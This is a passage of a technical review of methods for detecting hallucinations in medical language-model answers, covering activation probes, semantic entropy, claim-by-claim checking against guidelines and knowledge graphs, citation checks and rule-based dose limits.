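$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose an activation had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (0.5, −1, 2) and a constant of −1. The sum would be $1 + 1 + 1 - 1 = 2$, which gives a 0.88 probability of an error. An answer with the activation (1, 1, −0.5) would get 0.08. The real calculation has thousands of terms, but in *Grounding Probes* it takes less than half a millisecond once the model has processed the text.

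The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.73 for the smallest model to 0.80 for Llama-3-8B. These scores are slightly optimistic because Mishra and colleagues picked the best layer using the same 100 test questions. The probes beat agreement between samples by 6 to 11 points and token entropy by 13 to 31. For the two larger models, however, reading the probability of "Yes" as the reply worked about as well as the probe without any training, so the 400 labelled questions added almost nothing. Both methods also come close to using an LLM judge, since they prompt the model for a verdict even though the model never generates one.

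A more complex classifier probably wouldn't help much. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) compared logistic regression with twelve alternatives on three models with about 7 billion parameters each, and none of the alternatives did clearly better. Mishra and colleagues gained only 0.04 in AUROC from a small neural network. The choice of training examples seems to matter more.

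### Training on entropy instead of an answer key

The labels in the licensing test came from the exam's answer key, which experts had already written. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han et al., 2024) removed the need for an answer key by training a probe to predict whether a model's answers would vary in meaning.

For each training question, the model writes one answer with little randomness, and a program stores an activation. The model then answers ten more times at temperature 1, and the program computes the semantic entropy. The program divides the questions into high and low entropy at the point where the values within each group lie closest to the group's average. For example, entropies of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.6 and 1.9 would split between 0.3 and 1.6. The probe learns to predict the group from the stored activation. Once trained, it needs only one answer to a new question, which avoids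 the five- to tenfold increase in computation from sampling.

The activation can come from the end of the answer or from the last token of the question. In the second case, the probe can give a warning before the model has written anything.

Kossen and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions, one of them biomedical. Their probes generalized better to new tasks than probes trained on correctness, but found fewer errors than sampling. The researchers suggest that entropy is easier to predict because it is a property of the model, while correctness depends on facts outside it.

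Like semantic entropy, these probes miss self-consistent errors. The program labels questions that produce these errors "low entropy", so the probes learn to pass the wrong answers.

### Marking doubtful words in a long answer

A single score isn't much use for an answer of several paragraphs in which one citation is false. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) applied the probe formula to every token as the model wrote it, looking for invented entities such as names, dates and citations.

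An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. If the tokens of an invented citation scored 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the citation would get 0.9, whereas an average would give 0.4. Taking the highest score avoids the problem in the "anticholinergic toxicity" example, where averaging token probabilities hid the first token's low probability.

To get labels, the researchers had models write long, detailed answers, then had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and mark which entities it could support. On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. Also adjusting the model slightly during training raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90. The probes also did much better than uncertainty scores on HealthBench questions. This is the best evidence that probes can work on larger models.

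The labels are less reliable than the scores suggest. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In passages with planted errors, Claude found 729 of 904 errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 entities were invented, Claude would correctly flag about 81 of them but also flag about 142 of the 900 real ones, so nearly two thirds of its flags would be wrong. The true share of wrong flags is probably smaller, because the researchers wrote prompts that encourage models to invent details. But they also used Claude's labels to measure the AUROC, so some of the probe's apparent successes may be mistakes it learned from Claude.

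The probe runs without an LLM judge, but its training depended on one. Like other methods that score existing text, it can't flag omissions.

### Reverse Probing on clinical summaries

Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026), in *Reverse Probing*, used physicians' labels to find individual words in discharge summaries that the patient's record didn't support. Instead of generating new text, the program gives a model an existing summary, once with the record of the hospital stay and once without it. If the record supports a word, it should make that word easier to predict. One measure of the change at token $i$ is

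$$\text{PMI}_i = \ln p_i - \ln p_i^{-}$$

where $p_i$ is the token's probability with the record and $p_i^{-}$ its probability without. Suppose the record raises the probability of a drug's name from 0.05 to 0.60. The result is 2.48. If it raises the probability only to 0.06, the result is 0.18, which suggests that the name came from somewhere else.

The program combines this with hundreds of other measurements, including activations and how much the model draws on the record at each token. A classifier, usually based on decision trees, then scores every token. The researchers trained and tested it on 100 summaries by doctors and 100 by a language model, in which two medical experts had marked the unsupported passages.

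These passages made up only 7.3% of the tokens in the doctors' summaries and 2.1% in the others. AUROC can look good when errors are this rare, so Xiao and colleagues rely on AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. AUPRC is high when a detector flags many of the unsupported tokens and most of its flags are correct. Random flagging would score about 0.07 on the doctors' summaries and 0.02 on the others. The table compares Reverse Probing with the best of eight existing methods the researchers adapted to the task.

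| Model that read the summary | Doctors' summaries: best rival | Doctors' summaries: Reverse Probing | Model-written summaries: best rival | Model-written summaries: Reverse Probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
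| OpenBioLLM-70B | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

The gains on the doctors' summaries are large, but the comparison favours Reverse Probing. It was trained on expert labels for the same kind of summary, while most of the rival methods, such as token entropy, used no labels. The researchers also adapted several of the rival methods themselves. For semantic entropy, they asked a model to explain each sentence ten times and compared the explanations, which is quite different from answering a question ten times.

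The results are weaker on text written by a language model, which is the kind that matters for checking chatbots. With Llama-3.1-70B, Reverse Probing barely beat the best rival method. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models are more confident everywhere and because their program sampled too few of the larger models' layers. The model-written set also contains only about 114 marked passages, so small differences in scores on it are weak evidence.

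An unsupported statement isn't necessarily wrong. In one doctor's summary, the experts marked as unsupported an instruction to continue the patient's usual dose of metoprolol, a heart drug, because the record of the stay didn't mention it. The doctor may well have known about the prescription from elsewhere. The method also needs a record to compare against, and a patient's question to a chatbot usually doesn't come with one.

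Reverse Probing took less than 20 minutes to check 100 summaries, compared with seven to eight hours for methods based on repeated sampling.

### A probe for unclear questions

In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect whether a medical question is too vague to answer safely. The probe computes a score from the activation of the question's last token, before the model answers, so it detects unclear questions rather than wrong answers.

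The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite clear exam questions by removing clinical details, making descriptions vaguer or adding mild contradictions. They labeled each question as original or rewritten, so nobody had to grade answers. Across four models and three question sets, the AUROC for telling the two apart ranged from 0.89 to almost 1. These scores may partly reflect GPT-4o's writing style or the length of the questions, since removing details tends to shorten them.

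In one example, a user asked how to treat "a red itchy rash on my arm". The score was 0.82, above the threshold of 0.5, so the system asked for more information. After the user mentioned a new scented lotion and ruled out swelling and fever, the score fell to 0.39 and the model answered.

Liu and colleagues measured the benefit by replacing each flagged question with its clear original, as if the user had supplied the missing details. Accuracy rose by an average of 9.5 points. But every question in this test was vague, so always asking for clarification would probably have raised accuracy just as much without a probe. The gain also depends on users being able to supply every missing detail.

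Such a probe could still be useful, because users often leave out important details, as Bean and colleagues found. But "Which drugs should staff give an adult with anaphylaxis?" is a clear question, and a low score would not stop the model from recommending routine hydrocortisone.

### Whether a model "knows" that it is wrong

Probes may succeed because activations show whether a model is recalling something it learned, regardless of whether it is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. Researchers sometimes interpret the success of probes differently, as evidence that a model "knows" when it is wrong.

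In one example, a model says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. The name and the city often appear together in training text, so the model can produce this false statement by the same process as a true one. A wrong birthplace for an obscure person is more likely to be a guess.

The researchers had Llama-3-8B complete 12,293 factual statements, and it got 3,506 right. To sort the errors, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model gives its answer. If this changed the output probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, they counted the error as coming from a learned association. There were 1,406 such errors, and the other 7,381 were closer to guesses. They then trained separate probes to tell each type of error from correct answers. The table shows the AUROC for these probes and for two simpler signals.

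| Signal | Guesses | Errors from a learned association |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views (last row) contain no information about the model's answer, yet they detected guesses almost as well as the probes did. A high-scoring probe may therefore be detecting mainly how obscure the subject is.

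Associations caused about 29% of errors on the subjects with the most page views but about 1% on those with the fewest. If medicine follows the same pattern, probes may work worst on common conditions that many patients ask about.

Cheang and colleagues tested small models on general facts, and their sorting method creates some of the difference between the two groups. Still, other measurements of the models' activations gave similar results, and the explanation is plausible. A model would recall the outdated link between anaphylaxis and hydrocortisone in the same way as the link with adrenaline, so its activations might not show that the advice has changed.

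Firmly learned errors may still produce a detectable signal. The probes in Tan and colleagues' tests did better than chance on self-consistent errors, perhaps because a model can also repeat a guess. But the signal gets much weaker when a false statement is familiar, so it is too strong to say that the model "knows" it is wrong.

### What happens on new data

A probe can also learn features of its training set that have little to do with errors. *PARALLAX* (2026) criticises HaluEval, a common test set, for putting a correct and a false answer in the same prompt, which lets a detector succeed by using differences in wording. Answer length is another shortcut. In *Self-Attention as Transport*, Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026) studied measures based on attention, the weights that control how much each token draws on others. Removing the effect of length lowered the measures' AUROC by up to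 0.28.

The same attention pattern can indicate wrong answers in one dataset and correct answers in another. Errors in HaluEval tended to occur when attention was concentrated on a few tokens, while errors in the medical set MedHallu tended to occur when it was spread widely. A detector set up on HaluEval would therefore tend to rate MedHallu's wrong answers as more likely to be correct than its right ones. Dahlem and colleagues need some labelled examples to determine which pattern indicates errors.

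Mishra and colleagues used every question twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, so the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising a topic or a difficult question. They then changed one feature of the test at a time. AUROC fell by only 0.03 on medical specialties absent from the probe's training data, and by 0.10 when they rewrote the text as a patient's message, a clinical note or casual chat. Clinical notes caused the largest drop. Training on all four styles recovered about 0.06.

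The probes' AUROC fell more when they were tested on other exams. It dropped by 0.12 on MMLU's medical questions and by 0.21 on questions from Indian medical entrance exams, where it was only 0.52 to 0.60. Rewriting 100 of the Indian questions in the American style made no difference. The researchers conclude by elimination that the cause is probably how the exam writers wrote the wrong options. If so, the probes had partly learned to recognise one exam's typical wrong answers, and a chatbot's own mistakes may differ from those on any of these exams.

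On 84 real questions from the public, the probes scored about 0.7 for the two larger models, but 0.61 and 0.54 for the smaller ones. They also tended to reject correct statements that contained a negation, so a probe might flag correct advice such as "Do not give hydrocortisone routinely."

Other studies found more severe problems. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), researchers trained models on wrong answers, then found that an almost perfect AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 when they reworded the questions. Ordinary models may behave differently. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that even probes trained on unfamiliar kinds of text separated true from false statements poorly, so retraining a probe may not always fix the problem.

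A probe's probabilities also need correction. In the licensing test, they were off by an average of 34 percentage points. A standard adjustment, fitted on labelled examples, reduced this error to about 14 points.

### Closed models

Customers can't access the activations of most leading commercial models, so they can't train probes on them. The provider could run a probe itself, but customers would have to rely on the provider's tests of how well it works.

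The alternative is to use an open model's activations, as in Tan and colleagues' cross-model probe. Reverse Probing does the same with summaries its models hadn't written. *Grounding Probes* uses this approach to check whether an answer is faithful to a given passage. It averages the activations over the answer alone, because the passage and question are the same whether the answer is faithful or not.

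Evidence on whether such probes transfer between models is mixed. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe trained on one model could detect invented entities in other models' answers. *HACK* (2025) reports that a probe detected a model's errors less well when it was trained on examples that weren't specific to that model. An open model's activations can't show whether the commercial model was guessing.

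## Checking claims against medical sources

Checking an answer against a current guideline can expose errors, such as advice to give hydrocortisone routinely for anaphylaxis, that leave no sign in the model's probabilities, samples or activations. The usual procedure is to split the answer into single claims, retrieve passages relevant to each, test whether a passage entails or contradicts the claim, and combine the results. The passages can come from guidelines, research papers, drug labels or the patient's record.

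### A three-claim example

Suppose someone asks a model how to treat an adult with anaphylaxis, and it replies: "Give 500 micrograms of adrenaline into the outer thigh. Keep the patient flat or semi-recumbent. Then give hydrocortisone routinely." The program searches a collection containing both the current British guideline and the 2008 protocol, and retrieves one passage for each claim.

| Claim | Truth | Retrieved passage | Result |
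|---|---|---|---|
| Give 500 micrograms of adrenaline | Correct | Current guideline, on doses | Entailed |
| Keep the patient flat or semi-recumbent | Correct | Current guideline, on doses | Neither |
| Give hydrocortisone routinely | Wrong | 2008 protocol, on steroids | Entailed |

If the program flags every claim whose passage doesn't support it, it flags the correct advice on posture and passes the claim about hydrocortisone. If it flags only contradicted claims, it flags nothing.

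*MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) reports two scores for each answer. Faithfulness is the share of claims that the passages entail, and hallucination rate is the share that they contradict. This answer would have a faithfulness of 67% and a hallucination rate of 0%, although a third of its claims are wrong. Both mistakes come from retrieval. Given the guideline's section on posture and its current advice on steroids, the same program would classify all three claims correctly.

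An answer with more claims is also more likely to trigger a false alarm. If a program wrongly flags 5% of correct claims, independently of one another, and withholds any answer with a flagged claim, it will withhold about 40% of answers whose ten claims are all correct.

### Splitting the answer

Researchers usually have a language model split the answer into claims, and the model's instructions determine what gets checked. Under the rules in *MedSNIP* (2026), the model splits "X can cause drowsiness, dizziness, and confusion" into three claims in consumer health answers, but keeps most sentences and causal chains whole in answers about clinical cases. The model must also leave claims that look wrong uncorrected, because changing an incorrect "50 micrograms" to "500 micrograms" while splitting would remove the error before the claim is checked.

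Rules written for general text can discard medical advice altogether. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has the splitter exclude instructions and suggestions. All three sentences in the anaphylaxis answer are instructions, so none would be checked. A medical splitter needs to turn instructions like these into statements, such as "The recommended adult dose is 500 micrograms."

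Each claim must also make sense on its own. *CREDENCE* (2026) uses fixed rules to check for leftover pronouns, sentences with more than one fact, and repetition. It counts two claims as repeated if their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning) have a cosine similarity of at least 0.92. Two claims that differ only in the dose could easily reach that threshold.

### Who decides whether a passage supports a claim

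The entailment step can use a small classifier such as DeBERTa instead of an LLM judge. The classifier takes a passage and a claim, and outputs the probabilities that the passage entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither.

Ji and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label claims, then trained three medical language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to reproduce its labels. Together, the three models check a claim in about 0.3 seconds for $0.0004, compared with 2.1 seconds and $0.02 for GPT-4.1. They matched GPT-4.1's label 87.4% of the time, but their F1 score for contradictions, the label that matters most for finding errors, was only 41.3%. The finished system never calls GPT-4.1, but it can repeat GPT-4.1's mistakes because it was trained on its labels.

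Other systems prompt a language model to check claims. *MedAstra* (2026) instructs the model to assess "evidence support, not medical correctness". This is a narrower task than an LLM judge's, because the model can detect that a claim and a passage give different doses without determining which is right. A prompt in *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* instead tells the model that it is a medical expert and asks whether a statement is true, which makes the model an LLM judge even though it must also cite sources.

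A language model prompted to check an answer against a guideline passage may differ less from an LLM judge than its instructions suggest. Lee and colleagues found that judges often passed answers that contradicted the reference they were given when the answers matched what the judges had learned. A prompted model could do the same with a guideline passage, so a developer who uses one to check entailment still relies on an LLM judge, though in a more limited role.

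### Does the source exist, and does it support the claim?

A cited claim needs three separate checks: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim is right. *When fluency outpaces provenance* makes a similar distinction and notes that a list of references often shows only that the sources exist.

A database lookup can show whether a source exists. In the 2023 American court case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and searching a legal database was enough to show that the decisions didn't exist. A program can likewise search PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, for a title and check that the authors, journal and year match. This check requires no language model or medical knowledge.

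Language models with web search give fewer invented sources, but they still make claims that their sources don't support. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) found that only 40% to 70% of the web addresses given by models without web access were valid. GPT-4 with a search engine gave no invented addresses, but nearly half its responses contained at least one statement that its references didn't support.

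*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the full study, covering seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of responses. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. A language model made these assessments, and in the 2024 version it agreed with the consensus of three physicians 88% of the time. The models tested are now old, so rates for current models may differ.

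A claim can have a source and still be wrong, as with the advice on hydrocortisone, which a genuine 2008 document backs. Good citations can therefore make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* cites a randomised study in which clinicians trusted recommendations substantially more when they were split into claims and linked to guidelines. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians abandoned correct answers most often when they thought a citation supported the assistant's wrong answer.

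### How many questions the literature answers

Sometimes no passage exists to settle a claim. In *Introducing Answered with Evidence*, Baldwin, Dinh and colleagues (2025) measured how often this might happen, using 2,972 questions that physicians and researchers had sent to the company Atropos Health. They tested System and Perplexity, which search published research, and Alexandria, Atropos's own library of studies based on patient records and insurance claims. They tested Perplexity on a random subset of 1,739 questions.

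An answer earned a green badge if the retrieved text was relevant, directly answered the question, and supported everything in the answer. The share of green badges was 44.6% for System, 21.3% for Perplexity and 50.1% for Alexandria. At least one of the three earned a green badge on 72.7% of questions.

A missing green badge is weak evidence that no relevant study exists, because it depends heavily on the search system. Baldwin and colleagues conclude that published sources leave about 55% of questions inadequately answered, but that figure is the failure rate of System, only one of the two literature systems. Alexandria was the only source with a green badge on 17.9% of questions, so at least one of the two literature systems received one on about 55%. That leaves about 45% unanswered, and a better search might reduce this further. The two systems both received a green badge on the same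 question in only 11.1% of cases, barely above the 9.5% expected if their successes were unrelated.

A single LLM judge assigned the badges, which measure support, not correctness. All the authors work for Atropos, which owns the library that did best. Physicians probably send such a service questions they couldn't easily answer from the literature, so the unanswered share could be lower for ordinary patient questions.

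A later version of *Introducing Answered with Evidence* used seven language models. Two or more agreed on an answer 49% of the time, and adding Alexandria raised the share of questions with what the authors call reliable answers to over 64%. The models sometimes gave different answers even when they used the same publication, so finding the right paper doesn't guarantee the right answer.

Limited access to papers also makes claims harder to check. *Improving Health Question Answering with Reliable and Time-Aware Evidence Retrieval* (2024) searched 20.6 million PubMed abstracts because most full texts weren't freely available. Many abstracts state the main result, but a dose or an exception may appear only in the body of the paper.

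### MedFabric

In *MEDFABRIC*, Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier medical tests made errors too easy to detect. The first of their two reasons is writing style. In MedHallu, the test set by Pandit and colleagues, people wrote the correct answers and a language model wrote the false ones. A classifier that used only words and short phrases, with no fact-checking, separated them with 88.1% accuracy. Another that used features such as sentence length and punctuation reached 80.4%. A detector can therefore score well on MedHallu partly by recognising machine-written text.

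To remove this clue, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the correct answers, then create a false version of each by making a small factual change, usually to a word or a number. In one pair, one answer says that mortality was higher in people "with" head injuries and the other says "without". Another pair changes a threshold from 60 to 50. The researchers kept only false answers that an LLM judge preferred to the correct ones. The resulting 646 pairs have a median ROUGE-L of 0.95, so the two answers in a typical pair have almost the same wording. Classifiers based on style or word choice scored between 31% and 56%, where chance is 50%.

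The second reason is that earlier tests often gave the detector the exact passage needed to check the answer. Kwok and colleagues compared this setup with three others. The table shows macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and false answers. Random guessing scores about 50, and giving every answer the same label scores 33.3.

| Passage given to the detector | GPT-4o | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
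| Correct passage, supplied | 91.3 | 71.1 |
| Best match from a search | 89.5 | 68.2 |
| None | 60.2 | 57.4 |
| Wrong passage | 47.2 | 35.0 |

GPT-4o's detection score fell from 91% to 47.2% when the passage was wrong. The MedFabric abstract reports a fall from 91% to 35%, but the 35% is Qwen3-4B's score. Having to search for the passage lowered either model's score by only two or three points, because the search was unrealistically easy. Each question had one closely matching passage, which the search program ranked first at least 93% of the time. Adding 997 other medical passages lowered the scores by only another one or two points. MedFabric therefore shows how much a detector depends on having the right passage, but it doesn't measure how often a real search would find it.

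The wrong passages were also unlike most retrieval mistakes because they were mostly unrelated to the question. Their average word-overlap similarity to it was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for correct passages. The detector still had to choose between "correct" and "fabricated". Qwen3-4B's score of 35.0 suggests that it gave nearly every answer the same label, which is a different failure from relying on a persuasive but false source.

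A checker can screen out such passages by measuring their similarity to the question. When half the passages were wrong, declining to judge the half of cases whose passages were least similar to the question raised macro F1 from 61.0 to 74.2. This screen wouldn't exclude the 2008 anaphylaxis protocol, which shares many words with the question and could match it better than the current guideline.

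MedFabric also shows that detection can be much worse without an LLM judge. A DeBERTa entailment classifier given the correct passage scored 56.6 on these small factual changes, little better than guessing, while GPT-4o scored 91.3. The classifier had general training, and one trained on medical text might do better.

Detection also varied with the type of change. One detector that used the passages caught 76.5% of changed numbers but only 58.8% of flipped negations. It may therefore be better at catching a wrong dose than an answer that says "give steroids" when the source says "do not give steroids."

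The test is harder than ordinary use in one respect, because it includes only errors that a language model had already failed to detect. Some of these may not be real errors. Three reviewers checked 120 pairs. The paper calls them "expert clinicians" but establishes only that they had biomedical training. After resolving disputes against the full documents, the researchers confirmed 85.8% of the pairs as factual errors. The same reviewers scored 53.3 when asked to find the false answers, but they saw short excerpts that sometimes lacked the deciding fact, so their score can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's 89.5.

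### Outdated and conflicting sources

A wrong passage can mislead a model more when it is relevant to the question than when it is unrelated. In *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge*, Zhang, Zeng and Xin (2026) used a language model to write misleading passages for medical exam questions. Some imitated outdated guidelines, while others reversed a contraindication or confused two similar diseases. When models were given these passages before answering, their accuracy fell from 85.7% to 33.3%.

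The researchers designed each passage to support a particular wrong option and kept only the subtle passages, so an ordinary search wouldn't cause such a large drop. They also measured answering rather than error detection. Still, a detector that assumes the passage is true would fail in the same way.

Making a system rely less on retrieved text can reduce its accuracy when that text is useful. Astute RAG, which compares retrieved text with the model's own knowledge, did well on misleading passages but answered only 54.8% of questions correctly on a set where the passages were useful. Zhang and colleagues trained a program to choose among five ways of using the evidence, keeping the model's direct answer unless another seemed reliably better. Its accuracy was at least 69.2% in all seven test settings, compared with a low of 56.7% for FaithfulRAG, one of the strongest existing methods. However,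 the program relies on a second language model to judge whether the evidence is trustworthy.

A simpler remedy for outdated guidelines is to remove them from the collection. Someone has to keep the collection current, but this takes far less expert time than reading every answer. The publication date alone isn't enough to decide what to remove, since an old guideline may still be in force and a new paper may repeat old advice.

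Two current guidelines can also disagree. If they recommended different intervals before a second dose, a program that accepts support from any passage would pass both intervals, while one that flags any contradiction would flag both. Under the criteria in *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), a checker should assess whether the answer describes the evidence fairly and justifies its choice. It should not treat the conflict itself as an error or automatically prefer one type of study.

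Sometimes the evidence doesn't settle a medical question, and the correct answer is to say so. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) uses a benchmark whose possible answers include "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data". A program that compares a claim with a single positive trial could mark a confident claim of benefit as entailed, even if a review of all the trials found the effect uncertain.

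### Medical knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph is a database of concepts joined by labelled relations, such as "treats" between a drug and a disease. A program can search medical knowledge stored this way without interpreting a passage of text.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, tested this with a system called FAITH. GPT-4o extracts claims such as "dry cough is a symptom of bronchiectasis". The program matches the terms to the Unified Medical Language System, which contains 3.4 million concepts and more than 23 million relations, and finds the shortest path between them. If the path has $m$ relations $r_1, \dots, r_m$ and the claim states the relation $r$, the program computes their average similarity:

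$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos(r_i, r)$$

Two relations with similarities of 0.8 and 0.4 would give a score of 0.6. The program then lowers the score for long paths and paths through very general concepts. An LLM extracts the claims but does not judge them.

FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with ratings by 20 British clinicians, the highest of the automatic measures tested. The test covered only 16 questions. The rated answers also included official ones, which were clearly better than the models', so some of the correlation may come from easy comparisons between the two.

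Finding individual errors was harder. When clinicians marked the most incorrect claim in an answer, FAITH identified that claim with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59, so it missed about four in ten of them. A score for the whole answer can hide an error even when FAITH detects it. If nine claims scored 0.6 and one scored −0.8, the average would still be 0.46.

FAITH excludes any claim whose terms it can't match to the graph, so an answer can get a good score without being fully checked. Graphs also represent simple relations better than conditions and amounts. For example, a graph may correctly link adrenaline to anaphylaxis without showing whether the dose is 50 or 500 micrograms.

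Ji and colleagues combine a graph with retrieved text. In their example, an answer claims that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The retrieved passage doesn't mention Reye's syndrome, a rare but serious illness linked to aspirin in such children, and the text checker gives the claim a 0.93 probability of being entailed. The graph gives it a score of only 0.05. With $p$ as the text probability and $s$ as the graph score, the combined score is

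$$P^* = \sigma\big(\beta\,\text{logit}(p) + (1-\beta)\,\text{logit}(s)\big), \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The result in the example is 0.18, which implies that $\beta$ is about 0.26, so the graph has nearly three times the weight of the text. The program uses this formula only when $p$ is above 0.7 and $s$ is below 0.3, and otherwise relies on the text alone. The graph can therefore override a misleading passage, but it can't help a true claim that the passage doesn't support.

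This restriction exists because a gap in the graph can look like a contradiction. One graph, DRKG, covered 62.7% of the pairs of terms in the claims, and using it raised the share of Meditron3-8B's claims marked as contradicted from 14.6% to 27.3%. Ji and colleagues attribute this increase to false contradictions caused by DRKG's gaps. With BioPortal, which covered 94.2% of the pairs, the share was 15.7%, or 13.5% with the restriction. Coverage doesn't explain everything, though, because DRKG lowered the share for another model, Med-Qwen2-7B, from 20.7% to 10.4%.

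Ji and colleagues also report that, where adding the graph changed the verdict, people agreed with the combined method on 69.8% of claims and with text alone on 63.4%. The two methods gave opposite verdicts on those claims, so nobody could agree with both. The percentages add up to more than 100%, so they can't describe the same set of claims, and the size of the improvement is unclear.

A graph can also contain errors. *GraphMERT* (2025) reports that a language model misinterpreted medical relations and substituted its own broader knowledge when building a graph. A checker that relied on such a graph could repeat the mistakes it was meant to catch.

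### Omissions

The anaphylaxis answer also leaves out the second dose of adrenaline. Even if the program retrieved the right passages for all three claims, it would miss this omission because the answer makes no claim about a second dose. Most of the severe errors in *First, do NOHARM* were omissions, so checks of this kind may miss a majority of severe errors.

To find omissions, a program has to start from the source instead of the answer. *Guideline-Incorporated Large Language Model-Driven Evaluation of Medical Records Using MedCheckLLM* describes a system that turns a guideline into a checklist and has a language model check a medical record against each item. For anaphylaxis, the checklist would include the adrenaline dose, the patient's position and a second dose after five minutes if problems persist. The example answer would fail the item on the second dose.

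Medical experts choose the guideline because the language model was poor at suggesting one. One checklist can then serve many patients with the same condition, but its items still have to fit each patient. If a checklist written for adults is used for a small child, an answer with the wrong dose could pass every item.

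## Checks computed by fixed rules

An adult should take no more than 1,000 mg of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) at once. A program can compare a dose with that limit without using a language model. It gives the same result every time and can report which rule an answer broke. Fixed rules can also test whether the steps of an explanation are consistent with each other, without anyone writing down medical facts in advance.

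### From a sentence to a verdict

*Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 230 consumer questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen. In reply to one question from Reddit, GPT-4o-mini approved taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day. The daily total was within the general maximum of 4,000 mg, but each dose was twice the single-dose limit.

To catch this, a program would extract the drug, the dose and the number of doses per day from the answer. It would then calculate the daily total and look up the limits.

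| Check | Value in the answer | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single dose | 2,000 mg | 1,000 mg | Fail |
| Daily total | 2 × 2,000 = 4,000 mg | 4,000 mg | Pass |

One failed check is enough to flag the answer. The limits also depend on the product. The daily limit on the Tylenol Extra Strength label is only 3,000 mg, so the answer would fail both checks for that product.

Repeated sampling would probably miss many such errors. GPT-4o-mini gave its most common verdict in 92.6% of its runs on average, yet it approved 48.2% of the doses that the rules prohibit. GPT-5.6-terra was slightly more consistent, at 93.6%, and approved 14.9% of the prohibited doses. Including the label's dosing facts in the prompt improved accuracy but could make models overlook missing information. A model can therefore misapply a rule even when the prompt includes it, whereas a program that has the right numbers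 will compare them correctly.

However, the check may use the wrong numbers. If the answer had said "take four 500 mg tablets twice a day", the overdose would be the same, but a program that looks for a number followed by "mg" would extract a dose of 500 mg, calculate a daily total of 1,000 mg and pass the answer.

The check can also fail because nobody wrote the necessary rule. Suppose a model recommends 1,000 mg of paracetamol three times a day to someone who already takes a cold remedy containing it. The program extracts every value correctly and each is within its limit, but the program has no rule for adding up paracetamol from different products. Of the 230 test questions, 50 were mainly about taking several medicines, so this situation is not rare. The rule-based checker in Ghafouri's experiment missed every wrong clinical code because it also lacked the necessary rule.

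A program that checks answers against fixed rules can pass a dangerous answer because the drug is missing from its tables or because nobody had thought of the risk. In both cases, the result looks the same as for a safe answer. A better program would list the rules it applied and distinguish "within the limit" from "no rule found". That would reveal the missing drug, but not the risk nobody had thought of.

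### Interactions and allergies

Some rules check how two things relate, such as a drug and an allergy. If a patient's allergy list contains "penicillin", searching it for "amoxicillin" finds nothing, so the program has to know that amoxicillin is a penicillin.

*A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores these two kinds of rule separately. Dose limits and contraindications go into tables, which the program filters by values such as age and kidney function. Interactions and allergies go into a graph, where the program can follow links from a drug to its ingredients and from an ingredient to its class. The system checks doctors' prescriptions, but the same lookups would work on a drug that a chatbot recommends.

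If no dosing rule matches the patient exactly, the program uses a more general one. For a patient of 65 with severely reduced kidney function, it might use a rule for any kidney impairment or, if there is none, the standard adult dose. This is practical, but if nobody has entered a kidney rule for a drug, the program may check a patient with failing kidneys against the dose for a healthy adult.

Zhu and colleagues report that their system's F1 score on real hospital prescriptions was 13.4% higher than that of a conventional rule-based system. Their system uses fixed rules to generate database queries, but it relies on language models to extract facts from drug documents, plan the checks and write the final report, so the models can still introduce errors.

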